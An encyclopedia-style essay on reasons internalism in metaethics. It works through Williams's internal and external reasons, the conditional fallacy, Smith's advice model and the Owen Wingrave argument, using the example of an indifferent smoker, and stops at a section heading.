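# Internalism about reasons and value: can an agent have reasons it is not motivated by?

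## What the internalist claims, and what the claim is about

Internalism about reasons is a position in metaethics, which asks what values and reasons are rather than which acts are right. Internalists hold that a person has a reason to do something only if doing it is suitably connected to what that person already wants or could come to want. Externalists think that at least some reasons need no such connection. Bernard Williams introduced the terms of the dispute in *Internal and external reasons* (1979), and much of the later work is a reply to him.

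Suppose Mara smokes. Her doctor says that stopping would be good for her, and she knows that smoking damages the lungs and arteries. But she doesn't care about her health or about living a long time. Does she have a reason to stop?

### Reasons, desires and what is good for someone

"Reason" has more than one meaning, and the question about Mara is worth asking in only one of them. If a friend asks why she lit a cigarette just now, the answer may be that it calms her. That is a motivating reason, the consideration for which an agent acted. A normative reason is a consideration that counts in favour of doing something, whether or not anyone acts on it. Internalism is a thesis about normative reasons. Finlay and Schroeder, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* (2008), point out that motivating reasons obviously involve motivation. It is much less obvious that the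 reasons which justify an act do too.

The same fact can be both kinds of reason. Alvarez and Way, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* (2016), imagine a finance minister who brings in a tax on sugary drinks. That the tax will reduce child obesity counts in its favour, and it may also be why she acted. A corrupt minister might bring in the same tax because her husband's company sells low-sugar drinks. Suppose Mara gave up smoking because cigarettes had become too expensive. Her motivating reason would be the price, and it would still be an open question whether the damage to her lungs had counted in favour of stopping.

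The question is whether the harm from smoking is a reason for Mara not to smoke, not what she ought to do once she has weighed everything. A joke's being funny is a reason to tell it, even if the joker ought to keep quiet because it will embarrass someone at the table. Similarly, an externalist can grant that Mara's pleasure in smoking outweighs the harm and still insist that the harm is a reason against it. A strict internalist denies that the harm is any reason at all for Mara.

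*Reasons internalism* (Lord and Plunkett 2017) lists beliefs, intentions, desires and emotions, as well as acts, as things people have reasons for. So one can also ask whether Mara has a reason to want to be healthy, or to accept the value judgment that health is good or worth pursuing.

In this debate, "desire" is a broad technical term. Williams uses it for anything in what he calls an agent's motivational set, which includes dispositions to evaluate things in certain ways, patterns of emotional reaction, loyalties to people, and projects the agent is committed to. None of these has to be selfish. Mara is therefore more unusual than she first seems. She must have no urge to stop, no buried dread of illness, and no settled habit of thinking that people should look after themselves. Stopping must also not serve anything else she cares about, such as saving money or living to see a grandchild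 grow up. Otherwise there is no puzzle, because internalists can easily accept that a smoker has a reason to stop if she wants to keep her singing voice.

The doctor's remark to Mara is a value judgment about her wellbeing. Something is good for an agent if it benefits that agent, which differs from being good in general or morally good. Someone who gives a kidney to a stranger may do a very good thing that is not good for the donor. Benefit also differs from what the agent wants. Wiland (2015), in *Reasons for action*, notes that wellbeing, desires and motives are different things, even where theories built on them look alike. Whether Mara therefore has a reason is a separate question, since "it would be good for her, but she has no reason to do it" is not obviously a contradiction.

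### Two theses called "motivational internalism"

Philosophers have used the label "motivational internalism" for two quite different theses. Stephen Darwall separated them in 1983 and, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Moral Motivation*, coined the terms "existence internalism" and "judgment internalism" for them.

Existence internalism about reasons is the thesis, already described, that a consideration is a reason for an agent only if some fact about that agent's motivations holds. Most recent writers call it reasons internalism, or just internalism. Judgement internalism is the thesis that anyone who sincerely judges an act right or good thereby has at least some motivation to do it. As Rosati explains in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Motivation* (2006), present-day defenders allow that stronger desires can override this motivation and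 that depression or weakness of will can defeat it. But they deny that there can be an amoralist, a clear-headed person who makes sincere moral judgements and is wholly indifferent to them. They think anyone who seems to be an amoralist either has not grasped the moral words or is only repeating what other people call right.

Reasons internalism sets a condition for a consideration to be a reason, while judgement internalism sets a condition for a state of mind to be a sincere judgement. The two can also concern different people's motivations. Suppose the doctor judges that Mara has a reason to stop. For a reasons internalist, whether that judgement is true depends on Mara's motivations. A judgement internalist who extends the thesis to judgements about other people's reasons expects the doctor to have some motivation if the judgement is sincere.

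Either thesis could be true while the other is false. If only reasons internalism is true, what counts in favour of Mara's stopping depends on what she cares about. Suppose she cares about her singing voice. She could then judge, correctly and sincerely, that she has a reason to stop, and still be entirely unmoved, without any depression or weakness of will to explain it. If only judgement internalism is true, the damage to her lungs could be a reason for her to stop whatever she cares about, and anyone who sincerely judged that they had such a reason would feel some pull, at least when in good mental order. Mara is in good order and feels no pull, so she has not made that judgement, even though she has the reason.

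Lord and Plunkett go further and see a tension between the two theses. For a reasons internalist, the judgement that Mara has a reason to stop is a belief about her psychology. But if making that judgement is partly endorsing her stopping, it is unclear why such a belief should amount to an endorsement or move the person who holds it. At the least, an argument for one thesis does not by itself establish the other.

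Writers use these labels inconsistently. Many writers on moral psychology use "motivational internalism" for the thesis about judgement. Bernard Reginster, a scholar of Nietzsche, uses it for a condition on what can be valuable for an agent, which belongs on the existence side. Finlay and Schroeder add that some writers use "reasons internalism" for a different claim, that there is always a reason not to do what is morally wrong.

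### How strong the claim is

Reasons internalism is a family of claims. Finlay and Schroeder give it as a schema on which every reason must bear relation R to motivational fact M. The schema is neither true nor false until R and M are specified. Three ways of specifying them matter here, and they have different implications for Mara's case.

On the desire version, which is the most demanding, an agent has a reason to do something only if the agent already has a desire that the act would serve. Philosophers often call this the Humean theory of reasons, after David Hume, though they disagree about whether Hume believed it. On this version, Mara has no reason to stop, because stopping would get her nothing she wants. The agent must have the desire, but it does not have to motivate the act. If Mara had wanted to keep her singing voice without knowing that smoke was ruining it, she would have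 had a reason to stop but no inclination to.

The deliberation version requires less. It comes from Williams, who held that an agent has a reason to act only if the agent could reach the conclusion to act "by a sound deliberative route from the motivations he already has". The route is sound if the agent reasons correctly at every step, without false beliefs or ignorance of the relevant facts. It can include more than working out means to ends, since Williams counts the exercise of imagination as part of deliberation and accepts that it can create new desires. Still, the route "builds conservatively on what I already believe and care about", as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bernard Williams* puts it.

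On the internalist view, whether Mara has a reason to stop depends on details the case left open. Perhaps she knows the statistics but has never pictured the illness, with the oxygen bottle by the bed and the rest halfway up a short flight of stairs. If picturing it properly would make her dread it, and the dread would make her want to stop, then she has a reason to stop today, even though it does not yet move her at all. Or perhaps she nursed her father through the same illness, remembers all of it, and still does not care. Then she has no mistake to correct and nothing left to think through, so she has no reason to stop.

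Williams discussed a man very like this second Mara, who needs medicine but "consistently and persuasively denies any interest in preserving his health". If the man's indifference rests on no false belief, and no deliberation from his other motives would end it, Williams thinks we have to say that the man has no reason, in the internal sense, to take the medicine. But he warns that these are strong assumptions and that we seldom know them to be true. When we tell such a man that he has a reason, we often suspect that "really at some level he must want to be well". Mara's doctor probably suspects the same, and on the deliberation version the doctor would then be guessing about Mara's psychology and could be right. Williams makes no exception for prudence. Harrison and Craig (1998), in *Internal and external reasons*, an encyclopedia entry on Williams, report that for him even the distant future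 gives reasons only to people with a certain sort of prudential psychology.

Other philosophers keep the "would be motivated if" and change what follows the "if". Finlay and Schroeder list several candidates, including full information, vivid awareness of everything relevant, practical rationality and ideal virtue. If the test is what would move an ideally virtuous version of Mara, then even the Mara who nursed her father plausibly has a reason to stop, since some concern for one's own health looks like part of good character. Her actual psychology then has very little effect on whether she has that reason, which helps to explain why the philosopher John McDowell, who proposed the virtue test, counts as an internalist in some discussions and an externalist in others. The claim becomes empty if the condition is that the agent is motivated to do everything she has reason to do. Any such agent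 would trivially be motivated to do each of those things, and externalists can accept that.

The capacity version is weaker still. In *Metaethics and Nihilism in Reginster's The Affirmation of Life*, Hussain (2012) quotes Reginster's view that something can be valuable for an agent only if the agent is "capable of caring about or desiring" it. Reginster is writing about value. The same condition applied to reasons would be that an agent has a reason to do something only if the agent is capable of caring about what the act would bring about.

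Even the Mara who nursed her father may well meet this condition. People who never thought about their health do start to care about it after a heart attack or the birth of a child, often without any reasoning. Nothing in the case shows that Mara is different. She would fail the condition only if nothing could bring her to care, for instance because a brain injury had destroyed her concern for her own future. But Hussain stresses that the principle gives only a necessary condition on value. Mara is presumably also capable of caring about bottle tops, and it does not follow that they are valuable for her. So on the capacity version, her indifference does not rule out her having a reason to stop, but the doctor would need further grounds for thinking that she has one.

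The line between the deliberation version and the capacity version is blurry, and Williams accepts this. He sees "no fixed boundaries on the continuum from rational thought to inspiration and conversion". A night on a respiratory ward might change Mara by making her imagine what she had never quite imagined, or it might just frighten her. Only the first looks like deliberation, but observers, and perhaps Mara herself, could find it hard to tell which had happened.

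On both versions, an agent can have a reason that does not move it now. The Mara who has never pictured the illness has one on the deliberation version, and present motivation is not part of the test on the capacity version. Finlay and Schroeder treat the general point as uncontroversial, particularly where the agent does not know about the reason. Internalists can therefore reject the crude view that people only have reason to do what they feel like doing. They disagree with externalists about whether an agent can have reasons it could not come to be moved by, and the two versions set the limit of "could not" in different places.

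Internalists who agree on the condition may still disagree about why it holds. On the usual reading of the desire version, the desire is the source of the reason, so Mara has a reason to protect her voice because she wants to sing. The philosopher Christine Korsgaard holds that agents' reasons would motivate them if they were rational, but she explains this with a theory of what practical rationality is, without starting from any particular desire.

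The doctor's remark suggests a different view of Mara's case, ethical naturalism, which holds that facts about value are natural facts. Lord and Plunkett describe these facts as continuous with what the natural and social sciences study. On the versions that contrast most sharply with internalism, stopping is good for Mara because of facts about her body and circumstances, and her not caring doesn't change that.

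An internalist could accept all of this and still deny that Mara has a reason to stop. The two views conflict only if we add a premise that ties benefit to motivation. One such premise is that whatever is good for an agent gives that agent a reason. Another is Reginster's claim that nothing can be valuable for an agent who cannot care about it.

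## How a desire gives rise to a reason

In *Internal and external reasons*, Williams builds his account from a model that he calls "sub-Humean" and thinks is too simple. On this model, someone has a reason to do a thing if and only if doing it will serve some desire of theirs. This differs from the desire version in that serving a desire is sufficient for having a reason, as well as necessary. If Mara wants a cigarette and there is a packet in her coat, she has a reason to look in her coat.

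### Correcting the simple model

Williams's first correction is to start from the agent's whole motivational set, or S, and not only from desires in the narrow sense. Someone who visits an old teacher out of loyalty may not want to go, but the visit still serves their loyalty, which is part of S. Williams does not count needs themselves as part of S, though it is natural to say that people have a reason to get what they need. He thinks a need gives someone a reason only if meeting it serves something in S, so the man with no interest in his health may have no reason to take the medicine he needs.

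The next problem is false belief. A man wants a gin and tonic and thinks the bottle in front of him contains gin, but it contains petrol. Does he have a reason to mix the stuff with tonic and drink it?

Williams thinks that a man who wants gin, and mistakes a bottle of petrol for gin, has no reason to drink what is in the bottle. One argument that he does have a reason is that, if he drinks it, we can explain why by pointing to what he wanted and believed, and the explanation would have the same form if the bottle had held gin. But Williams thinks that claims about reasons also concern the agent's rationality, and that they should match what the agent could correctly conclude by deliberating. He therefore adds the restriction that a desire gives no reason to act if it depends on a false belief, or if the agent is wrong that the act would satisfy it. The man's desire to drink what is in this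 bottle depends on his false belief that it is gin. His desire for gin does not depend on that belief, but drinking petrol won't satisfy it. If he drinks the petrol, he still acts rationally, given what he believes.

People can therefore be wrong about their own reasons. The gin drinker thinks he has a reason that he lacks, and someone else may have a reason without knowing it, like the Mara who wants to keep her singing voice and has no idea that smoke is ruining it. Williams adds that the unknown fact must bear fairly closely on what the agent is doing. If there is gold under a field in another country, it would be odd to say that everyone who wants money has a reason to dig there, and more natural to say that they would have a reason if they knew. Williams does not say exactly how closely the fact must bear on the action, but he thinks this depends on whether the agent's ignorance helps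 to explain what the agent does.

An agent can also be ignorant of part of S. Williams is more cautious about this case, because an unconscious desire can explain an act without giving any reason for it. For example, a man might scrub his hands all day because of an unconscious wish to be rid of some guilt. The scrubbing expresses the wish symbolically but does nothing to fulfil it, and nobody thinking sensibly about how to be rid of guilt could conclude that they should scrub their hands.

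That leaves the question of what an agent may do to get from S to an action. On the simple model, the only step is finding a means to an end. Williams thinks that merely discovering that one thing causes another is not yet practical reasoning at all. Practical reasoning comes in when someone picks the cheapest or most pleasant of several means, and the person's other motivations settle what counts as cheap enough or pleasant enough. He allows several further kinds:

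- An agent can fit projects together, for instance by doing one now and the other next year.
- Where two projects conflict and no timetable will save both, the agent can consider which matters more. Williams warns that this does not require a single currency in which to measure them.
- An agent with a vague end can make it specific. Someone who wants an entertaining evening still has to decide what would be entertaining.
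- An agent can imagine an outcome more fully, which can remove a desire as well as create one. A couple who long to live in the country may picture the place in February and stop longing.

Smith (2024), in *Rethinking the Moral Problem*, suggests that imagining something counts as reasoning because it tests whether an agent's attitudes cohere. If picturing a state of affairs would please you because of what it is like, then coherence requires that you also be disposed to bring it about when you think you can. On this reading, imagination reveals what the agent is already committed to, so Williams can let it create new desires and still say that the agent's reasons start from S.

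### The formula

Williams gave his preferred wording of the condition in 2001, according to *Practical reason* (2006), a chapter in a book about him. It amounts to this:

> A has a reason to φ **only if** a sound deliberative route leads from S to A's φ-ing.

Here A is a person, and φ stands for any verb of action, such as "stop smoking". S is A's current motivational set, including elements A is unaware of. A deliberative route is a series of steps of the kinds just described, and it is sound if no step depends on a false belief or faulty reasoning. The route must exist, but A need not have taken it.

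"Only if" makes a route necessary for a reason, but the formula does not guarantee a reason wherever there is a route. Phan (2008) points out in *Are There Internal Reasons?* that someone could accept the formula and still think that nobody has any reasons. The simple model was stronger because it used "if and only if". In the 1979 paper, Williams still seems to treat a route as enough. He is willing to say that an agent has an unknown reason when learning some nearby fact would dispose the agent to act because of something in S. He also says that more or less ambitious deliberation can count towards someone's having a reason. But his case against externalists needs only the necessary condition, because externalists believe in reasons without routes.

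The formula also does not explain why a desire should produce a reason. Phan asks why what I would want if I were well informed should give me reasons when what the president wants does not. Pointing out that my informed desires can move me does not answer the question, because my misinformed desires can move me too, and the fact that something can move me does not show that I have any reason to let it. Phan also describes a man who wants to stay dry and believes that getting under a shelter would keep him dry, but feels no inclination to go there. He plainly has a reason to take shelter. Phan thinks we can explain this only by appealing to a requirement to take effective means to one's ends, and doubts that an internalist can supply such a requirement without admitting some form of externalism.

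An internalist can reply that this requirement is part of what "sound" means. The man in the rain has an end, and correct reasoning would lead him to the shelter, so he has a reason to go even though he stays put. On this reply, the rules of good reasoning are not extra reasons that must themselves serve a desire. That seems a fair way to defend the formula as a test for reasons, but an internalist who thinks that desires are the source of reasons must still answer Phan's question about why desires matter in the first place.

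### Two routes for Mara

Suppose the Mara who nursed her father through his illness has a motivational set that includes her pleasure in smoking, her fondness for the friends she smokes with, and her pride in never fussing over her body. Stopping smoking would serve none of these, and she can easily afford the cigarettes. As before, she has no mistake to correct, and picturing the illness leaves her unmoved.

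She does have one vague end that might give her a reason to stop smoking, which is to live well. But if she honestly thinks living well consists in long evenings smoking with her friends, making the end more specific leads her away from stopping. None of her other motivations offers a starting point. Since no deliberative route leads from her motivations to stopping, she has no reason to stop. This conclusion relies only on the claim that such a route is necessary for having a reason.

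Now add one thing to S. Mara is sixty, she has a granddaughter aged three, and she wants to see the girl grow up. The route might then go as follows:

1. She makes the wish more specific. It would not be enough for her to be alive somewhere in a bed. She wants to be at the girl's eighteenth birthday, and well enough to dance.
2. She works out what this requires, which is another fifteen years in reasonable health.
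3. She corrects a false belief. She had assumed that after forty years of smoking the damage was done and stopping would make no difference. Her doctor explains that it would still improve her chances.
4. She chooses a means. She could stop overnight or cut down over a few months, and her dislike of being watched and pitied makes her prefer to do it quietly and slowly.
5. She sets the wish against her pleasure in smoking, which is still in S. Timing won't reconcile them, because smoking now and stopping when the girl is eighteen would defeat the purpose.
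6. She concludes that stopping would serve something she cares about, and she has some motivation to do it.

At the fifth step Mara might decide that she would rather have the cigarettes. She would still have a reason to stop, but her other reasons would outweigh it. She also had this reason before she spoke to her doctor, when she believed it was too late. The smoke does the same damage to both Maras' lungs, but the damage counts against smoking only for the Mara with the wish. To conclude that she has a reason to stop, we have to go beyond the formula and assume that a route like this one is enough for a reason.

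### The conditional fallacy

Deliberating soundly would change Mara, and some of her reasons depend on her not having changed. This is a problem for restating Williams's condition as the claim that she has a reason to do something only if she would have some motivation to do it after deliberating soundly.

Suppose that Mara has decided to stop smoking because of her granddaughter, but she reasons badly after a glass of wine. She tells herself that one cigarette doesn't count, then that the evening is spoiled anyway, and by midnight she has emptied the packet. It seems obvious that she has a reason to throw out the cigarettes in the kitchen drawer. Now imagine a Mara who always reasons soundly. She would never believe that one cigarette doesn't count, so the cigarettes in the drawer are no danger to her and she has no motive to throw them out. The restated condition therefore implies that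 the actual Mara has no reason to throw them out. That can't be right, because the actual Mara does reason badly after wine, and the cigarettes are a danger to her.

Philosophers call this mistake the conditional fallacy. Shope (1978) described it as a general hazard in philosophical definitions, and Robert Johnson applied it to reasons in 1999. Hyun (2015), in *Internalism, Ideal Advisors and the Conditional Fallacy*, quotes Johnson's account. The fallacy is to analyse a claim as a conditional, "if X happened, Y would happen", and overlook the ways in which X's happening would interfere with the rest. Here the claim is that Mara has a reason to throw out the packet, X is her deliberating soundly, and Y is her having a motive to throw it out. The claim is true, but X would prevent Y, so the conditional is false. The gin drinker likewise has a good reason to check what is in his glass, but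 if he already knew all the relevant facts, he would have nothing to check.

An internalist might try to avoid the problem by stopping the deliberation early, and the philosopher Kate Manne does something like this. On her version of internalism, whether an agent has a reason depends on whether she would end up with some motivation after an ideal adviser had reasoned with her. Hyun explains how Manne can handle the case of the gin drinker. The adviser tells him only that the glass does not contain what he thinks, and asks whether he would like to know what is in it. By the end of that short conversation, he is keen to find out.

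Hyun accepts this reply for the gin drinker but then describes a lonely woman who has every reason to ring an old friend. Talking to anyone exhausts her for weeks, so after even a brief exchange with an ideal adviser, she would no longer want to call her friend. The case is far-fetched, but it shows that the test can destroy the motivation it is supposed to detect.

Williams's own wording works better than the restated condition because it refers to a route, not to the person Mara would be at the end of it. If she knows what wine does to her, she can reason from that fact to throwing out the packet. Williams seems to have been aware of the issue. Tubert (2016), in *Sound Advice and Internal Reasons*, cites his reply to McDowell, who proposed that our reasons are those of a person with ideal practical wisdom. Williams answered that a sensible adult should take into account the ways he falls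 short of that ideal. But an agent's faults can also interfere with the deliberation. By the third glass Mara cannot reason soundly about the packet, and it makes little sense to ask what she would decide if she reasoned soundly while unable to do so.

### The ideal self as adviser

The philosopher Michael Smith answers by separating the person who deliberates from the person who acts. Peter Railton drew a similar distinction in his work on what is good for people. Tubert explains Smith's distinction with his version of an example from Gary Watson. A woman loses a game of squash so humiliatingly that she wants to smash her opponent in the face with her racquet. The example raises the question of what she has a reason to do.

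One way to answer is to treat her ideal self as an example to follow. A fully rational version of the player would want to walk over and shake her opponent's hand, so on this "exemplar model" that is what the actual player has a reason to do. But the actual player is furious, and if she gets within reach she will use the racquet. Smith proposes the "advice model" instead. We ask what the fully rational version would want the actual player to do, given how angry she is. She would want her to leave the court and calm down. In the notation Tubert uses, with A+ for the idealized version of A and C for A's actual circumstances, the models differ as follows:

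On the exemplar model, A has a reason to φ in C if and only if A+ would want to φ in C. On the advice model, A has a reason to φ in C if and only if A+ would want A to φ in C.

This model accounts for the case of Mara's kitchen drawer. The ideal Mara has no need to throw out her own cigarettes, but she knows about the wine and would want the actual Mara to throw hers out. The model also fits a remark by Williams, quoted by Phan, that compares the internalist's attitude toward an agent with that of "an imaginative and informed advisor" who takes the words "If I were you" seriously.

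The adviser has to treat some of the agent's psychology as given and correct the rest. Otherwise, the gin drinker's adviser would tell him to drink the petrol he mistakes for gin. Tubert proposes separating desires that depend on other desires from those that don't. Someone may want to catch the number 5 bus only because she wants to go to the beach and thinks the bus goes there. If it doesn't, her adviser should ignore her desire for the bus but respect her desire for the beach. Mara's adviser would likewise treat as given her wish to see her granddaughter grow up. But if Mara wanted low-tar cigarettes because she believed they were harmless, her adviser would ignore that desire.

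Critics object that the advice model loses the link between reasons and motivation that made the view internalist. Tubert quotes Johnson's complaint that an adviser's desire about what someone else should do is not a motivation to do anything. David Sobel makes a related point, which the squash case illustrates. The player's reason to leave is that she is about to lose control. If she hasn't noticed how angry she is, this fact doesn't move her, and it can't move her ideal self, who is calm. So neither would act for the reason that the player has on the advice model.

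Tubert replies that we should look beyond these two versions of the player, because it is enough if the actual player could, in her circumstances, act for the reason. She might notice that her hands are shaking and walk off because of it. That reply works for this case, and it restores Williams's link between reasons and what the actual agent could come to be motivated by. Sobel would prefer to give up the link. He is an unusual critic of Williams because, as *Internalism, (Super)fragile Reasons, and the Conditional Fallacy* (2003) notes, he agrees that an agent's motivational set makes it the case that the agent has reasons. He thinks the best accounts of that kind allow for what he calls "fragile" reasons, which Williams's condition excludes. So one can think that all reasons come from desires and still deny that every reason has to meet Williams's condition.

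Philosophers also disagree about how much the adviser should concede to the agent's weaknesses. Smith and Philip Pettit once argued that the advice model leaves room for external reasons, which would be good advice that the agent can't recognize or respond to. Tubert thinks the squash case rules this out. If the adviser drops "shake her hand" because the player can't control herself, she should also drop any advice that the player can't recognize or respond to. But one could equally say that the player did have a reason to shake hands and was in no state to act on it. Tubert answers that telling her to shake hands would then not be advice, just as it would not be advice to tell a friend who was late for work to fly there by flapping her arms.

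### Smith's revision

If Mara has no relevant desire, the advice model alone does not guarantee her a reason to stop smoking. Even after we correct her mistakes and make her desires coherent, the resulting adviser may well not care about Mara's lungs either. In *The Moral Problem* (1994), Smith held that all fully rational agents would end up with the same desires about what to do in any given circumstances, whatever desires they started with. If those shared desires included a concern for one's own health, every smoker, including Mara, would have a reason to stop.

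Smith wanted this convergence because he thought that moral requirements give everyone reasons, whatever they happen to want. It therefore had to include every possible rational agent, not just actual people. If everyone alive happened to want only to maximize pleasure in the world, their agreement would be an accident, and people with different desires would have had different reasons. Other philosophers doubted that convergence would occur. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Richard Joyce, for example, accepted Smith's account of reasons but argued that the desires people end up with depend on the desires they start with.

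Thirty years later Smith concedes that his argument for convergence fails. He imagines two excellent philosophers, "Shinger" and "Shcanlon", modeled on Peter Singer and T. M. Scanlon. Each considers the other's premises carefully and finds grounds for rejecting them. Each ends up with a coherent set of desires, but Shinger's are utilitarian, while Shcanlon's fit a morality of principles people can justify to one another. To show that ideal reasoners converge, we would have to say which philosopher had started from bad premises. We could not appeal to what ideal reasoners would want, since that is what we were trying to find out. In 1994 Smith had blamed such disagreements on groupthink or intellectual arrogance. He now admits that he could not say what either was without assuming the answer.

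His new argument starts from what it is to be an agent. An agent forms beliefs about how to get what it wants and acts on them, and it can do this well or badly, much as a parasite can be good or bad at living off its host. The best agents reliably do what they have most reason to do, without depending on luck. Smith argues that someone whose desires are merely informed and coherent depends heavily on luck. What she wants this year may lead her to wreck what she will want in ten years, and other people may get in her way. So Smith's ideal agent also wants everyone to be able to learn how to get what they want and to get it, and wants not to interfere with anyone who is doing so. Anyone who lacks these two desires is open to criticism. The reasons that come from them hold for all agents who can have reasons, and Smith identifies them with moral reasons.

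All other reasons depend on what each person wants, and Smith says he was wrong in 1994 to require more than that. Under the revised theory, Mara therefore has no reason to value health for its own sake if she doesn't already. She may still have a reason to stop smoking, because Smith counts a person's future self among those whose abilities matter. If smoking will leave her unable at seventy to do what she will then want to do, she has a reason to stop even if she is indifferent now. Williams would not accept this, because deliberation from her present motivational set could not lead her to that conclusion.

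The argument probably wouldn't persuade someone like Mara. She could agree that she is a less reliable agent than she might be and still ask why she should mind. Saying that reliability is built into the ideal doesn't answer her. Smith also leaves open whether his conception of the ideal agent is the best one, and he grants that the argument is very vague about how much weight the reasons to help and not to interfere have.

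He keeps the advice model and supports it with a new example. A man wants only pleasure, and would get more of it in the long run by eating an apple than by eating the chocolate in front of him. His ideal self would eat the apple without a struggle. The actual man can resist the chocolate only through painful self-control, and an adviser would have to count that pain. If the pain is bad enough, he does not have most reason to eat the apple. Similarly, an adviser to the Mara who wants to see her granddaughter grow up would have to count the misery of withdrawal, which the ideal Mara would never have to go through.

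## The argument that a reason must be able to explain action

Williams also argued against external reasons, starting from the fact that reasons can explain what people do. His main example in *Internal and external reasons* is Owen Wingrave, a character from a Henry James story. All of Owen's male ancestors were soldiers, and his family tells him that he must join the army too, for the sake of family pride. Owen hates everything about military life. He has no desire to enlist, and no sound deliberation from the things he does care about would lead him to.

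Owen's family might still say that there is a reason for him to enlist. They would not take this back if someone convinced them that nothing in his motivational set supported enlisting, because their claim was never about his motivations. They are claiming that he has an external reason, which need not be a moral one, since family honour may have little to do with morality. Williams asks what such a claim could mean and whether it could ever be true.

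His argument has four premises:

1. If something is a reason for Owen to enlist, then Owen could enlist for that reason, and it would help to explain why he did.
2. Only something that motivates people can explain what they do intentionally.
3. An external reason is there whether or not Owen has any motivation to act on it. So it could help to explain his enlisting only if he came to believe in it, and the belief gave him a new motivation.
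4. His family would be right about the reason only if he could reach this new motivation rationally, and he could do that only by deliberating from motivations he already has.

If Owen could deliberate his way from his present motivations to enlisting, he already has an internal reason to enlist. Otherwise he has no reason to enlist, so in neither case does he have an external reason.

### Whether Owen could act for the reason

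Reasons tend to move people. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Max and Caroline are deciding whether to have dinner at the Alcove. Caroline mentions that the onion rings are the size of doughnuts, Max mentions how hard it is to park, and they feel a tug in each direction. The tug is an imperfect sign that these are reasons.

Williams makes the stronger claim that a consideration can't be a reason for someone unless that person could act on it. One might object that he is confusing normative reasons with motivating reasons, and that only motivating reasons have to explain anything. Sobel (2001), in *Explanation, Internalism, and Reasons for Action*, quotes Williams's answer from a later paper: "It must be a mistake simply to separate explanatory and normative reasons." That seems right as a general point. If nobody could ever act on the considerations that count in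 favour of acting, it would be hard to see what they had to do with action.

But a general link allows for exceptions, as Finlay points out in *The Obscurity of Internal Reasons* (2009). Perhaps people usually want to act on their reasons but sometimes lack this desire. We could then explain many actions by citing people's reasons, even if a few reasons could not motivate the people who had them. Owen's grandfather may well have enlisted for family honour, so family honour can be someone's reason for enlisting, but Williams needs the further claim that it could be Owen's.

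Sobel thinks that this further claim is either too weak to support internalism or is just internalism itself. If it means only that family honour moves Owen to enlist in some possible world, almost anything will pass the test. A woman with no interest in counting blades of grass might acquire one through radical brain surgery, so the test would not rule out her having a reason to count them now. We could exclude the surgery by adding that the consideration must move her after sound deliberation from her actual motivational set. But that is internalism itself, so the amended claim can't be an argument for it.

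A defender of Williams can reply that he never needed this premise to establish internalism by itself. In the 1979 paper, the restriction to sound deliberation appears later, when he asks how Owen could rationally acquire a new motivation. That keeps the argument from being circular. It also means that philosophers can agree that people must be able to act on their reasons without conceding anything to internalism. According to Robertson in *Reasons and Practical Possibility*, many externalists do agree, including many Kantians and Aristotelians.

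Other critics think people can have reasons they could never act on. Sobel imagines a distinctive taste that people are glad to have tried once but have no wish to try again. Someone who knew the taste would advise a friend to try it. The friend's reason to try it is how it tastes, but that can't move the friend, who doesn't know the taste, or the adviser, who doesn't want to taste it again. Sobel calls a reason "fragile" if an agent would lose it by becoming ideally informed, and "superfragile" if nobody could have the reason and be moved by it at the same time.

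In *Recent Work on Internal and External Reasons*, Brunero defends a similar case from Mark Schroeder. Nate loves surprise parties but can't stand them when he knows about them in advance. A surprise party is waiting for him in the living room. That seems to be a reason for him to go in, but it will stop being one as soon as anyone tells him about it.

Internalists have tried to explain the case away. Kieran Setiya, discussing a related example, suggests that the party gives Nate a reason to be glad if he goes in, but no reason to go in. Hille Paakkunainen points out that Nate could end up in the living room only by accident, however wise and well informed he was. She finds it hard to believe that someone ought to do something that anyone in that position could do only by accident.

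Brunero answers that Nate clearly ought to go into the living room, and that what people ought to do depends on what they have most reason to do, so a reason to be glad afterwards isn't enough. He also thinks we already accept accidents of this kind. A man whose gin contains an undetectable poison ought not to drink it, though only luck will stop him. Brunero admits that the cases differ, because a fully informed drinker could reason his way to leaving the glass alone, whereas a fully informed Nate would no longer have any reason to go in. But he thinks this difference does little to weaken the critics' case, and he concludes that Williams's premise is false and his argument unsound.

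Brunero seems right that the premise, as Williams states it, is too strong. But the internalist could add an exception for reasons that vanish when the agent learns about them. Owen's family could not use this exception, because Owen knows all about his ancestors and that knowledge has not destroyed any reason he had. Nate's reason also depends on his motivational set, since he would have no reason to go in if he didn't love surprises.

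Sobel draws a similar lesson. He drops the explanation condition but still thinks that reasons come from the motivational set. He uses Groundhog Day to distinguish a sign of something from its source. According to the tradition, if a groundhog goes back into its hole on 2 February, there will be six more weeks of winter, but nobody thinks that the groundhog causes the cold. Similarly, what people would want if they were well informed could be a reliable sign of their reasons without being the source of them. Williams's condition is compatible with its being only a sign or also the source. Sobel thinks that philosophers should argue about the source, and that whether every reason could motivate the agent is a less interesting question.

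### How a belief could move him

Few philosophers deny that people need some motivation to act intentionally, but they disagree about where it comes from. On a view that many trace to Hume, it always comes from a desire or something like a desire. Finlay objects that motivation is a causal process, and we usually have to find out by observation what causes what. Perhaps the belief that family honour is a reason could move Owen without any desire.

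Williams grants that believing something to be a reason can itself motivate people, though not always enough to make them act. He points out that a man who believes that family honour is a reason to enlist is already disposed to enlist, and to have certain feelings and approve of certain things. Enlisting would therefore serve something already in his motivational set, so he has an internal reason to enlist. To show that Owen had a reason before he came to believe this, an externalist has to explain why acquiring the belief was a discovery and not merely a change in him.

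Externalists might argue that rational people are generally disposed to do what they believe they have reason to do, so this disposition would move Owen as soon as he believed his family that he had a reason to enlist. Williams replies that this doesn't tell us what Owen would be believing. He thinks the belief must be, or at least imply, that Owen would be motivated to enlist if he deliberated rationally, whatever he wanted to begin with. The disposition doesn't explain how that could be true, which was the original question.

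An externalist can reject this translation. Perhaps Owen would come to believe that his family's history counts in favour of enlisting, and we can't restate that belief in terms of what would motivate him. Williams finds such a belief obscure, while to an externalist it seems ordinary, but neither reaction is much of an argument.

Owen's family may also be trying to do more than describe his reasons. As Queloz explains in *Internalism from the ethnographic stance* (2024), Williams later suggested that telling people they have a reason can help to make it true, and Miranda Fricker has developed the idea. Suppose Owen wants his grandfather's respect. If his grandfather keeps telling him that family honour is a reason to enlist, Owen may begin to care about family honour, and then he will have that reason. This would explain why people say such things to someone who is plainly unmoved. But the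 family would get only part of what they want, because their claim was false when they made it.

### Whether a rational change has to start from what he wants

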